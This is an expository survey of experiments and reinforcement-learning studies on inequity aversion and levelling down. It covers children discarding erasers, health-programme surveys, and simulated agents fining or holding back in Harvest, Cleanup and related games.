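Experiments with children replace burning with throwing something away. An experimenter gives two children the same number of erasers and has one left over. Throwing it away takes nothing from either child, but the result is still Pareto-dominated, because one child could have had another eraser without leaving the other worse off.

In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, Shaw and Olson (2012) found that children aged 6 to 8 would throw away an eraser even when they could have kept it. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, only a child with a β above 1 would do this, and Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values. *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* reports that many adults, when dividing money with another person, took less than they could have had without reducing the other person's share. Whenever they did this, the outcome became more equal.

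Caring about fairness isn't the same as caring about the gap, though. Medical Xpress (2016) reported a study that compared two versions of the choice:

- When children could keep the spare eraser or bin it, those aged 4 to 6 tended to keep it and those aged 7 and 8 preferred to bin it.
- When they could give it to the other child or bin it, the younger children were more likely to bin it and the older ones were more likely to give it away.

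The younger children seem envious, since they threw away an eraser when they would otherwise have had less than the other child. The older children were willing to create inequality as long as they weren't favoring themselves. Someone who disliked inequality itself would have thrown away the eraser in both versions.

*The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies Between Two Children* (2024), a review co-written by the psychologist Shoham Choshen-Hillel, describes an experiment in which 70 children aged 6 to 8 could give a spare eraser to one of two other children or throw it away. More than 90 percent of those in the United States and Israel threw it away, as did about 70 percent of those in China. Envy isn't a likely motive, because the child choosing had nothing to gain or lose. When the spare item was a smartphone or money, about half still chose to throw it away.

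Adults made a similar choice when they imagined managing a company with one new computer and two outstanding employees. Most left the computer in its box because they thought others would call them unfair if they gave it to either employee. According to the review, people no longer find the unequal result unfair if a coin toss decides who gets the extra item. This suggests that they mainly want to avoid favoritism, or the appearance of it. But Dawes and colleagues' students also knew that chance had set their incomes, and they still paid to reduce high incomes. The difference may be that the students often had less than others themselves, whereas someone sharing out erasers between two other children doesn't.

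### Refusing extra years of life to the better-off

Health surveys ask people to compare outcomes in which they have no obvious stake. For *Exploring social welfare functions and violation of monotonicity* (2004), Abasolo and Tsuchiya interviewed 973 people in Spain face to face and asked them to choose between two health programmes that cost the same. The higher social class had a life expectancy of 75 and the lower class 70. Programme A would give both classes 2 more years, while programme B would give the lower class 4 more years and the higher class none.

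Interviewers asked people who chose B to choose again with a smaller gain for the lower class, and kept reducing that gain until it was 2 years. At that point the lower class did equally well under A and B, but the higher class got 2 fewer years under B. Yet 57 percent of all respondents still preferred B, choosing (75, 72) over (77, 72).

The first survey didn't let respondents answer that the programmes were equally good, so people who cared only about the worst-off may have picked B arbitrarily. Reducing B's gain in small steps may also have led some people to stick with B for too long. To check for these effects, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2009), in *Is more health always better?*, reported a second survey with life expectancies of 78 and 73. It reduced B's gain for the lower class to 1.5 years, which made B the worse programme for both classes. Of the 327 people who answered this version,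 165 (50.5 percent) still chose B. Another version, which asked the questions in random order, gave almost the same result.

These respondents preferred (78, 74.5) to (80, 75). If the score is the total minus a weight times the gap, their choice implies a weight of more than 1.67, well above the limit of 1 for two parties. Unlike moderate egalitarians, about half of this sample chose an outcome that was worse for everybody. Giving priority to the worst-off can't explain this choice, because the lower class also did worse. At most 21 percent of the respondents made choices that were all consistent with maximin.

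A separate group of 341 people could say that two programmes were equally good. One programme gave both classes 2 years, and the other gave the higher class an extra half year. Only 13 percent were indifferent, as maximin requires, while 49 percent rejected the extra half year. When the extra was 2.5 years, 63 percent rejected it. This choice is close to the test for monotonicity, which most respondents failed.

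The respondents may have been thinking about money as well as health, since the class with longer lives was also richer. Abásolo and Tsuchiya tested for this by asking about rich and poor people who had the same life expectancy. About 80 percent preferred a year for each group to 2 years for the rich alone, but only 53 percent preferred it to 2 years for the poor alone. Some respondents were therefore using health to make up for poverty. The choices were also hypothetical, and the respondents gave up nothing themselves by turning down years of life for strangers. The survey is good evidence that many people endorse levelling down when they consider a policy, but weaker evidence that they would do it themselves.

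### Efficiency and concern for the poorest

People who dislike inequality often make the same choice as people with other motives. Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), give the example of someone who receives the middle payoff and chooses between (9, 8, 4) and (8, 8, 8). Choosing (8, 8, 8) might show a dislike of gaps, but it also gives the larger total and the most to the poorest person. If (11, 10, 9) is also an option, only someone who dislikes gaps has a reason to choose (8, 8, 8).

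Economics students in Berlin faced choices of this sort. In one set, called envy games, the student deciding had a middle income that didn't depend on the choice. One option was best for both of the other people. Another had the smallest gaps but left both the poorest and the richest person with less money. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that students will choose the option with the smallest gaps, but 70 percent chose the one that was best for both. The other 30 percent chose a dominated outcome, although avoiding it would have cost them nothing.

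In two further versions, the option with the smallest gaps also paid the student the most, so the formula predicts that even selfish people will choose it, but only a sixth of the students did. In one of these versions, 77 percent gave up 22 percent of their own payoff so that the others could have more.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of games. Their subjects were more willing to make sacrifices to raise everyone's payoffs, particularly low ones, than to reduce differences. Engelmann and Strobel describe the basic version of Charness and Rabin's model as selfishness plus a weighted sum of the total payoff and the lowest payoff. If both weights are 1, levelling down from (10, 4) to (4, 4) lowers the weighted sum from 18 to 12. With any positive weight on the total, destruction that benefits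 no one lowers the sum.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt object in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2004) that Engelmann and Strobel tested students of economics and business, who chose the subject themselves and learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found that people from other fields had a much weaker preference for efficiency.

The two sets of experiments also differed in whom players had to hurt. In the envy games, a student could bring down the richest person only by hurting the poorest, which anyone who cares about the poorest has a reason to refuse. In the money-burning and random-income games, players could take from the richest alone, and the poorest lost nothing unless they were paying to do it. Someone might be willing to take from the richest but not to make the poorest poorer. So the envy games are strong evidence against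 the Fehr-Schmidt formula as a general account of people's choices, but they don't show that people are unwilling to level down the rich.

According to Blake et al. (2015), several types of experiment have found that adults will pay more to avoid being behind than to avoid being ahead. This does fit Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which assumes that α is at least as large as β.

### Burning the earnings of people who used a language model

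Experiments can most clearly separate whether people object to undeserved earnings or to inequality by keeping everyone's money the same and varying only how they earned it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) did this by varying whether people could get help from a language model. It first paid people £0.20 for each of five grids in which they correctly counted how often an emoji appeared. Some had no help, while others could press a button to see the correct answer from a language model.

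A further 491 people in the UK then decided whether to destroy these workers' bonuses. They saw only workers who had earned the full £1 by counting all five grids correctly. Each decider had 40 tokens worth a penny each, and every token spent destroyed five pence of the bonus. The deciders couldn't gain anything by spending tokens, and they couldn't influence how the workers did the task because the workers had already finished.

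When the worker had had no access to a model, deciders destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus on average, and at least half of them destroyed nothing. The losses grew with each grid for which the worker had used the model:

| Grids counted with the model | Average share destroyed when deciders saw actual use | Average share destroyed when workers reported their own use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
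| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

At least half of the deciders destroyed some of a worker's bonus if the worker had used the model even once, and at least half destroyed a fifth or more if the worker had used it every time. Deciders destroyed slightly more when a worker reported not using the model than when they could see that the worker hadn't used it, perhaps because some didn't believe the report.

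Inequality of income can't explain why the losses rise, because every worker had the same bonus. If deciders compared their 40 tokens with the worker's 100, the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that 70 percent of them would destroy three quarters of the bonus, whether or not the worker had used the model. If they compared total pay, it predicts no destruction, because they had £2.65 to the worker's £2 and destroying the bonus would widen the gap.

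Perceived unfairness fits the results much better. Deciders tended to destroy more when they rated the workers as lazier, and Niszczota and Grützner conclude that people were punishing workers for gains that had taken too little effort. They also call the burning a form of inequity aversion, but that is true only if inequity includes unequal effort for equal pay. Temkin's egalitarianism could allow for this, since he thinks inequality is bad only when it is undeserved.

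However, the stakes were small, since destroying 36 percent of the bonus cost a decider about 7 pence. Each decider also judged all thirteen kinds of worker, which may have encouraged them to treat every additional use of the model as worse, although Niszczota and Grützner found a similar pattern in the first block of decisions alone. Unlike Dawes and colleagues' students, the deciders could only destroy money or leave it alone, so some may have destroyed a little because there was nothing else to do. That could explain part of the 10 percent lost by workers who had no access to a model, but not why heavy users lost more than three times as much.

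An agent trained with the Fehr-Schmidt formula couldn't distinguish earned advantages from unearned ones, because the formula's only inputs are payoffs. An agent with fewer apples has the same incentive to fine a neighbor that worked for its ten apples as a neighbor that has ten because it started beside the best trees.

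## Simulated agents rewarded for reducing inequity

In Take apples, a player who cares only about its own apples has no reason to press the button, and the selfish agents that Hughes and colleagues trained did not press it. Agents with the envy term did, removing apples from the player with the larger supply without getting any of them. Agents can therefore learn by trial and error to level down when the Fehr-Schmidt formula rewards it, at least in a small game with a button that does this.

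*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) rewrites the two-player formula in a form that shows the size of this incentive. While a player is behind, its utility is (1 + α) times its own payoff minus α times the other player's. With α at 5, eating an apple adds 6 to that player's utility. Removing one of the other player's apples adds 5, and the button can remove ten or more at once.

Suppose again that one room holds twenty apples and the other holds ten. If the player with ten never presses the button, it finishes with a utility of −40. If it presses after the other player has eaten ten, both finish with ten apples and its utility is 10. If it presses at the start, the other player gets nothing, and with β at 0.05 its utility is 9.5. So the player has a strong incentive to press, but it gains only 0.5 more by waiting until the two would finish equal.

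Hughes and colleagues tested the guilt term in two companion games. In Give apples, the better-supplied player can press a button that adds apples to the other room without giving up any of its own. In Dictate apples, one player starts with all the apples and can press a button to send the other whatever it hasn't eaten. Agents with the guilt term pressed these buttons significantly more often than selfish agents, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only make them lose apples. Their giving closed the gap, which the envious player in Take apples could do only by destroying apples.

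### How the agents compare themselves

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in a game of 1,000 steps agents eat apples at different times. If they compared rewards one step at a time, an agent would seem rich when it ate an apple and poor at the next step. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent a running total in which older rewards count for less. At every step, the program multiplies the old total by a number below 1 and adds the new reward. If that number is 0.9, an apple counts for 1 when the agent eats it, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. An agent that ate an apple at every step would settle at a total of 10. Every agent can see the others' totals.

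An agent is therefore behind when it has recently earned less than others. An agent that has eaten the most over the whole game can still count as behind if it has spent the last forty steps walking to another patch.

Smoothing also makes the weights stronger than they look, because the program subtracts the penalty at every step until the gap fades. With a multiplier of 0.9, a lead of one apple counts for 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of nearly 10. A β of 0.05 then has roughly the effect of 0.5 in the original formula. A β of 0.2 would act like 2, well above the level at which an agent that is ahead gains by going without an apple. A designer who checked the smoothed reward against limits worked out for final payoffs could easily approve a weight ten times too large.

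### Policing the apple field

In Harvest, apples never regrow on an empty square with no other apples within two squares, but if there are three or more, an apple has a 5 percent chance of regrowing there at each step. Selfish agents don't learn to leave the last apples in a patch because, as in Cleanup, the loss comes much later than the reward.

One agent with the envy term was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. When a neighbour starts to overharvest a patch, its running total rises and the envious agent's reward falls immediately, so the envious agent learns to fine the neighbour while the overharvesting continues. Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the envy penalty, and the penalty's benefit disappeared.

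But the agents lost a lot of reward through this policing. Only apples and fines affect extrinsic reward in Harvest, and a missed shot carries no fine, so the group's return is the number of apples eaten minus 51 for every hit. Hughes and colleagues plot these two parts separately and conclude that envy produces cooperation "in a grossly inefficient manner", with huge losses to fines. The groups with envy still had a much higher return than the selfish ones, because they ate enough extra apples to more than offset the fines, at 51 apples per hit.

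### What one fine does to everyone's reward

An agent's reason to fire doesn't depend on whether the fine saves any apples. Suppose one player is at 10 and the other four, including the one that fires, are at 0. The table applies the original formula with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

| Player | Extrinsic reward before | After the fine | Subjective reward before | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | −40 | 9.5 | −238.8 |
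| Player that fires | 0 | −1 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0 | −12.5 | −0.5 |
| All five together | 10 | −41 | −40.5 | −245.5 |

Before the fine, the player that fires loses 12.5 in subjective reward for being 10 behind one of the four other players. Afterwards, it loses 1 for the shot, 3.75 for being 1 behind each of the three bystanders, and about 0.49 for being 39 ahead of the target. Its subjective reward therefore rises by about 7.3, while the group loses 51 in extrinsic reward. With these weights, firing raises the player's subjective reward once the leader is about 4.2 ahead.

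The bystanders gain even more, about 12 each, because the leader ends up with less and they give up nothing. Four of the five agents therefore learn from a higher reward after the fine, although nobody has received anything. The sum of the subjective rewards would still show the damage here, because the leader's loss is so large, but each agent trains only on its own subjective reward.

This calculation applies both penalties, whereas Hughes and colleagues report the effects of envy and guilt separately. Without guilt, the player that fires would end at −4.75. The calculation also ignores smoothing, which prolongs the effect. If the leader eats an apple at every step and the multiplier is 0.9, one shot drops its running total from 10 to −40. The total takes about fifteen steps to climb back above zero, and the leader doesn't count as ahead during that time.

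### Guilt in Cleanup

Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where agents have to clean polluted water before apples will grow. A fine can discourage an agent from staying among the apples, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. The guilt term does, because cleaning produces apples for others, which shrinks the lead the agent is penalised for. In groups of five agents with guilt, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large return without losing it to fines.

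However, this worked only when nearly all the agents had the guilt term. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents quite exploitable, because selfish agents can live off the cleaning that the guilty ones do. In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly. An agent's lead over the others in that game depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a poor guide to when the agent should hold back.

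Guilt can also cause levelling down if its weight is too high. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retrained the same kind of agent in their own version of Cleanup. With a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating and the group harvested nothing. An agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though the cleaner would soon have apples too. Refusing an apple kept the penalty down without helping the cleaner. Smoothing would make this more likely, because the agent is penalized many times for the same small lead.

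Mohamed and colleagues fixed the misjudgement by adding a forecast of each agent's future reward to its running total, so that a cleaner no longer looked poor. The forecast doubled the group's return in a test where agents estimated one another's rewards instead of observing them. But when each agent could see only part of the map, the forecast became unreliable, agents reacted to leads that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed. An agent penalised for inequality can therefore give up reward because of a gap that is only a measurement error.

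### When the better-off have done nothing wrong

In Harvest and Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues' agents all have the same abilities and earn the same for each apple. An agent that is ahead has usually eaten too fast or left the cleaning to others, so fining whoever is ahead is roughly the same as fining wrongdoers. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) removes this link between being ahead and doing wrong. In its version of Harvest, five agents earn 0.5 for each apple and five earn 1.5, so the second group earns three times as much even if everyone eats with equal restraint. Agents have a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps, instead of a fine.

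Selfish agents overharvested, and the low earners were more aggressive than the high earners. With inequity aversion, at an α of 3 and a β of 0.05, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners collected the remaining apples, so the penalty on inequality left one group with almost everything. The unequal rewards probably caused this outcome, because the same weights had outperformed selfish training when all ten agents earned the same.

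Demir and colleagues explain the low earners' inactivity by the size of the penalty for being behind. But the formula doesn't reward staying still. If every high earner is 3 ahead of a low earner, the low earner loses 5 at each step. Eating an apple would give it 0.5 and shrink its gaps to five agents, which together would add about 1.3 to its subjective reward. The low earners probably never learned this, because the penalty is large at every step whatever they do, and the effect of one apple is easy to miss. Their inactivity is wasteful for them, but it isn't levelling down, because the high earners got the apples.

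### Social value orientation

A second reward in the same study came closer to levelling down. It used social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. For an agent, the designer plots its running total on one axis and the average of the others' totals on the other, then measures the angle of the line from the origin to that point. The angle is 45 degrees when the agent's total equals the others' average. The agent receives its own reward minus a weight times the distance between the actual angle and a target, which Demir and colleagues set at 45 degrees.

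If an agent is at 5 and the others average 10, the angle is about 63 degrees, 18 more than the target. The agent can remove the whole penalty by rising to 10 or by bringing the others down to 5. The angle depends only on the ratio, so the social part of the reward is the same whether everyone has 1 or 100. Under inequity aversion, a gap of 5 instead brings the same penalty at any level, but both penalties disappear when everyone is equally badly off.

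Rising to 10 also brings extrinsic reward, so an agent would prefer it to bringing the other agent down if both were equally easy. But a low earner can bring a high earner down more easily than it can catch up. It needs three apples to match one of the high earner's, while a single shot stops the high earner from eating for 25 steps. Demir and colleagues' settings multiply the running totals by about 0.89 at each step, so the target's total has shrunk to about 6 percent of its earlier value by the time it returns.

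Both groups fired equally often in this experiment, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were aiming at the high earners to reduce the gap. That is the most natural explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The high earners might also have been hitting one another, perhaps because they spent more time in the richest patches, and only a count of who hit whom would rule this out. Overall, this reward still produced higher returns and less time out of the game than inequity aversion did.

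### Comparing each agent with its own range

Demir and colleagues argue that the mistake lies in comparing raw rewards. They give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner serves five extra years regardless of the outcome, because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. The betrayer looks like the victim if only the raw sentences are compared, although five years is the betrayer's best possible result and three is the partner's worst.

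Their fix scores each agent by where its running total falls between the lowest and highest totals it has reached, from 0 at its lowest to 1 at its highest. The social part of the reward then compares these scores. Suppose a high earner's total has ranged from 0 to 15 and a low earner's from 0 to 5. If they are now at 12 and 4, both score 0.8, and the low earner no longer has any reason to shoot.

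Demir and colleagues also gave each type of agent its own weight on the social terms, higher for the high earners, and let agents estimate distant agents' scores from what nearby agents passed on. With rescaling and these two changes, both groups harvested actively, agents fired less than under ordinary inequity aversion, and the high earners no longer spent more time out of the game. Because the main comparison tests all three changes together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rescaling.

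Rescaling removes the incentive to harm an agent for earning more, but it leaves the envy term in place. Suppose the high earner has a bad spell and falls to 6, which is 0.4 of its range, while the low earner does well and reaches 4.5, which is 0.9. The high earner now counts as behind, although it still has more. In Demir and colleagues' Harvest settings, the high earners' envy weight is 18, shared among nine others, so this gap subtracts 1 from the high earner's reward at every step. The high earner can avoid this penalty by shooting the low earner. It therefore has an incentive to make the poorer agent even worse off, which would widen the gap in raw reward.

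The scale also depends on each agent's history. An agent that others have kept out of the field since the start has never reached a high total, so a few apples can put it at the top of its range. By the same measure, Ben's and Anna's sight would each be at the top of their own range, so there would be no inequality between them. That removes the reason to damage Anna's eyes, but only by ignoring the kind of undeserved difference that Temkin thinks is unfair. This fix gives low earners no compensation for their bad luck, even if the designer believes they deserve some.

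### Later tests against selfish agents

Mohamed and colleagues also tested Hughes and colleagues' design in a larger version of Harvest, with seven agents and the same fine, which takes 1 from the agent that fires and 50 from the agent it hits. They chose the weights in trial runs and then trained eight new groups. Selfish agents earned a combined 211 per episode. Inequity-averse agents averaged a combined −1,935, about what they would lose from 38 successful fines if none of them ate anything. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the loss to agents firing at one another.

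The average is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 4,576, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of it. The failure to harvest was much more consistent. Nash welfare here is an average of the agents' returns that gives low returns extra influence and counts negative ones as zero. It was 0.2, plus or minus 0.1, compared with 30.1 for selfish agents.

Training with a beam that takes away so much reward may also be unstable in general. In one setting, a purely benevolent type of agent, which estimated the others' rewards and gained when they gained, averaged −1,604. But when agents could observe the others' true rewards, benevolent ones earned 657 and only the inequity-averse ones ended with negative reward. With nine agents, nearly every type with a social term lost reward overall, and the inequity-averse type lost by far the most, at −12,818.

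*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), which appeared online only in July 2026, compared pairs of agents in both original games. In its version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table gives the group's total return over an episode of 1,000 steps. The researchers used different maps and training algorithms, so the two figures in each row are comparable only with each other.

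| Game | Researchers | Agents | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Wei and colleagues | 2 | 120 | 140 |
| Cleanup | Mohamed and colleagues | 3 | 373 | 820 |
| Cleanup | Mohamed and colleagues | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Cleanup | Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | 313 | 345 |
| Harvest | Wei and colleagues | 2 | 490 | 430 |
| Harvest | Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

Inequity aversion does better in Cleanup, where guilt gives agents a reason to work for others, although the advantage nearly disappears with seven agents. For the groups of three and seven, Mohamed and colleagues selected weights with an α of zero for this design, so guilt produced the whole improvement. With five agents, the poorest agent earned 96, compared with 5 in a selfish group.

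In Wei and colleagues' Harvest, inequity-averse agents earned less than selfish ones and also shared slightly less equally. New agents often fire by accident, but all of these agents quickly learned not to. Without fines, inequity aversion didn't stop them from stripping the field, and hardly any apples were left at the end of an episode. The figures come from one random seed per method, so a small difference, such as 490 versus 430, could easily be chance. Still, they show that the envy term doesn't reliably produce the policing that made Hughes and colleagues' agents successful.

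### Whether the harm is useful punishment

Hughes and colleagues defend the fines as a way to make restraint more rewarding. In the short term, an agent that overharvests earns more than one that holds back. If fines fall mainly on overharvesters, this advantage shrinks until holding back becomes the better choice. They expect fines to fall this way because an agent can often avoid them by keeping away from contested apples, which is itself a form of restraint, and because agents avoid firing at others that might fire back. They add that the policing has to emerge first, which can happen in Harvest because the agents start by overharvesting.

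The paper's results support this defence. The envious groups earned more reward than the selfish ones even after subtracting what was lost to fines, so over a whole episode the fines didn't leave the group worse off. The group total doesn't show whether the fined agents also ended up better off, but a critic who called every fine levelling down would be judging the fines over too short a period.

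However, the envy term rewards a fine whether or not it brings any of these benefits, as the results from Take apples show. In Demir and colleagues' game, the high earners could be ahead without having done anything wrong, and they still spent more time out of the game under social value orientation. Punishment was therefore useful in Harvest mostly because the agents that got ahead in that game were usually the ones doing the damage.

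A designer who wants deterrence could reward it more directly, for example by penalising an agent when a neighbour takes the last apples in a patch. But the designer would need to know in advance which behaviour harms the group. Inequity aversion is appealing partly because the designer only has to compare rewards. This comparison is a reasonable substitute when agents have equal opportunities and a fine can change what they do. When either condition fails, inequity aversion rewards an agent for harm that helps nobody.

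Removing the envy term doesn't solve the distributive problem either. In Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest, the benevolent agents that saw one another's true rewards together earned three times as much as selfish agents, but one of them took about 560 of the total reward of 657. The poorest agent got less than 1, compared with about 28 for the poorest in a selfish group.

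## Simulated agents trained on objectives that also value efficiency

A designer who wants to avoid both widespread fining and one agent holding nearly all the apples can train the agents on a welfare function for the whole group. Researchers usually want this function to be efficient (strictly monotone), equitable (a Pigou-Dalton transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score) and impartial, so that (10, 4) and (4, 10) score the same. Efficiency rules out levelling down. The negative of the variance is equitable and impartial but not efficient, because it rises when somebody destroys the better-off agent's surplus.

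Two functions do most of the work in this literature. The generalised Gini function sorts the levels from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight that shrinks as the level rises, and adds up the results. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues, uses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The other function is the product of the levels. Both fall when 6 units disappear from (10, 4), and both rise when the better-off agent gives away 3:

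| Outcome | Generalised Gini (weights 1/2 and 1/4) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | 4.5 | 40 |
| (4, 4) | 3 | 16 |
| (7, 7) | 5.25 | 49 |

Both the generalised Gini function and the product of agents' levels can fail to penalise levelling down. If the last weight in the generalised Gini function is zero, the best-off agent's level doesn't count. This happens in the AI Economist's equality times productivity, which for two agents gives a weight of 2 to the worse-off and 0 to the better-off. The product fails when one agent has nothing, because (10, 0) and (4, 0) both score 0. In its experiments with the product, *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* adds a small constant to each level and sums the logarithms, which makes the score strictly increasing in every agent's level even when one agent has nothing.

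Unlike comparisons of raw rewards, the product ranks outcomes the same way even if one agent receives three times as much reward per apple, because every outcome's product triples. Unequal rewards per apple, like those Demir and colleagues gave their agents, therefore create no reason to shoot the agents that receive more.

### What the best-off agent lost

Zimmer and colleagues tested their functions in Job Scheduling, a small grid where four agents share one resource. Only one agent fits on the resource's square, and it earns 1 for each step it spends there. They trained some groups in which every agent shared its estimates with all the others, and some in which agents exchanged information only with neighbours. They used the generalised Gini function and α-fairness with α at 0.9, which is close to the product of the agents' rewards. The table gives average rewards per step. The column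 for the other two agents is the total minus the best-off and worst-off agents' rewards.

| Agents | Total | Worst-off | Other two together | Best-off | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| Generalised Gini, all share | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| α-fairness, all share | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Generalised Gini, neighbours only | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
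| α-fairness, neighbours only | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| Fair-Efficient Network, decentralised | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a lower value means more equality. When all the agents shared their estimates, the best-off agent lost about 0.68 under the generalised Gini function and the other three gained about 0.59 between them. This redistribution had a small net loss of about 0.09, mostly from taking turns, since the resource earns nothing while one agent moves off and another moves on.

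In the last row, by contrast, the Fair-Efficient Network, an earlier method, is fairer by the index than the generalised Gini agents that communicate only with neighbours (its coefficient of variation is 0.84, against 1.07), but nearly all the improvement comes from its best-off agent earning 0.16 less. Its three poorer agents together earn 0.28, against 0.27 for the three poorer Gini agents. The results vary a lot between runs (the best-off agent's reward has a spread of about 0.25 in both groups), so this comparison is weak evidence about the two methods, but it is a good reason to report the best-off agent's reward next to any fairness index.

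### A reward for being average

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, built the Fair-Efficient Network around a reward for each agent instead of a score for the group. Agent i receives

(ū/c) / (ε + |u_i/ū − 1|),

where u_i is the agent's average reward per step so far and ū is the average of these across all agents. The constant c is the largest reward an agent can earn in one step, and ε is a small number, 0.1 in the experiments, that prevents division by zero. The numerator pays every agent when the group does well. The denominator penalises an agent for being away from the average, above it or below.

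Jiang and Lu prove that if every agent maximises this reward and the group reaches the joint optimum, the result is Pareto-efficient and equal. To prove efficiency, they suppose that the group leaves some of the resource unused. The agents could then split the unused part in proportion to what each already has. Nobody's ratio to the average would change, but the average would rise and so would every agent's reward, so the group wasn't at the optimum. To prove equality, they suppose that agents above the average give up the excess and that others then use it.

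Both arguments apply only if anyone can use the resource. In the (10, 4) example with c set at 1, each agent's reward is about 13.2. It would be 70 at (7, 7), but the pair can't reach (7, 7) if the better-off agent's extra 6 units are useless to the other. The joint optimum is then the levelled-down outcome (4, 4), where each agent's reward is 40, so the better-off agent triples its reward by giving up 6 units.

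Even when the resource can be shared, a single agent doesn't choose the joint outcome. Jiang and Lu assume that one agent hardly affects the average, ū, because self-interested agents will use up a limited resource anyway. An agent above the average that treats ū as fixed gains by doing less until it reaches the average, whether or not other agents take what it leaves. This incentive mostly remains if the agent counts its own effect on ū. In a group of ten, an agent above the average but below about five times the average still gains by earning slightly less.

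Whether that does any harm depends on the environment. In Jiang and Lu's second test, named after the Matthew effect (the rich get richer), ten agents of different sizes and speeds chase three stationary targets. An agent that eats a target earns a reward of 1 and becomes bigger and faster, and a new target appears elsewhere.

| Agents | Targets eaten in total | Worst-off | Best-off | Coefficient of variation |
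|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 791 | 1 | 202 | 0.86 |
| Inequity-averse | 702 | 2 | 152 | 0.80 |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 830 | 79 | 94 | 0.06 |
| Single policy, same reward | 251 | 23 | 26 | 0.06 |

With the Fair-Efficient Network, the best-off agent ate fewer than half as many targets as the best-off selfish agent, but the worst-off ate 79 instead of 1, and the total rose slightly. Zimmer and colleagues later improved the training of selfish agents, which then ate almost twice as much, so the higher total may only reflect a weak baseline, but the worst-off agent's gain is too large for that to explain.

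The network contains a controller that switches every few dozen steps between four sub-policies. One learns to eat targets. Jiang and Lu trained the others only to behave randomly and differently from one another, and these learned to sit in separate corners, away from the targets. An agent in a corner deliberately does less, but the targets it leaves remain available to other agents. When Jiang and Lu replaced the corner-sitting with random movement, the total barely changed (834), but the worst-off agent's share dropped from 79 to 66. So in this game, holding back does benefit other agents.

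In the bottom row of the table, a single policy trained on the same reward, without the controller, reached the same coefficient of variation, but every agent ate less than a third as much. The reward would be roughly three times higher in the richer group. Jiang and Lu's explanation is that efficiency is hard for a single policy to learn from this reward. The single policy took about 6,000 episodes to settle, against 300 for the full network.

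### Doing badly because the others do

Zimmer and colleagues reran the Fair-Efficient Network in settings where holding back helps no one. In one variant of the Matthew game, only two of the ten agents could eat a particular one of the three targets, which went to waste if they left it alone. Those two should therefore end up with more than the others, and under α-fairness they did eat many of the restricted targets. Under the Fair-Efficient Network, they collected no more than the rest. This result is the closest in this section to levelling down by training. It is also expected from the reward, since eating a target that the others can't have moves an agent away from the average.

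The result was worse in a traffic simulation, where nine agents each controlled the lights at one junction in a three-by-three grid. Each agent's reward was the negative of the waiting time at its junction. The Fair-Efficient Network spread the waiting more evenly than lights that changed at random, but it had the longest total wait of any method. Agents trained on the generalised Gini function had the shortest total wait.

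To find out why, Zimmer and colleagues first trained the traffic-improving sub-policy alone for 400 episodes. It did as well as selfish agents, but performance collapsed when the controllers began to switch between sub-policies. In their explanation, several agents probably picked a bad sub-policy at the same moment, which lowered the average. The remaining agents were now above the average and could get closer to it by also doing badly, which lowered it again. They call this a "vicious circle" and report seeing it in several environments.

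If they are right, agents learned to make their own junctions worse without helping drivers at any other. But the explanation is a guess by a team with a competing method, and a plot of which agents switched, and in what order, would settle whether it is right. The traffic test has another problem, which is that Jiang and Lu designed the reward for positive levels. If the average is negative and c is positive, an agent at the average receives the lowest reward, so without some adjustment the formula would have rewarded agents for moving away from the average.

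### How a sound objective ends in waste

The generalised Gini function doesn't reward levelling down if all its weights are positive, and neither does the product if all the agents' levels are positive. Under these conditions, the score falls whenever one agent does worse and no other does better. However, this guarantees only that the highest-scoring outcome is Pareto-efficient, and training may not reach that outcome.

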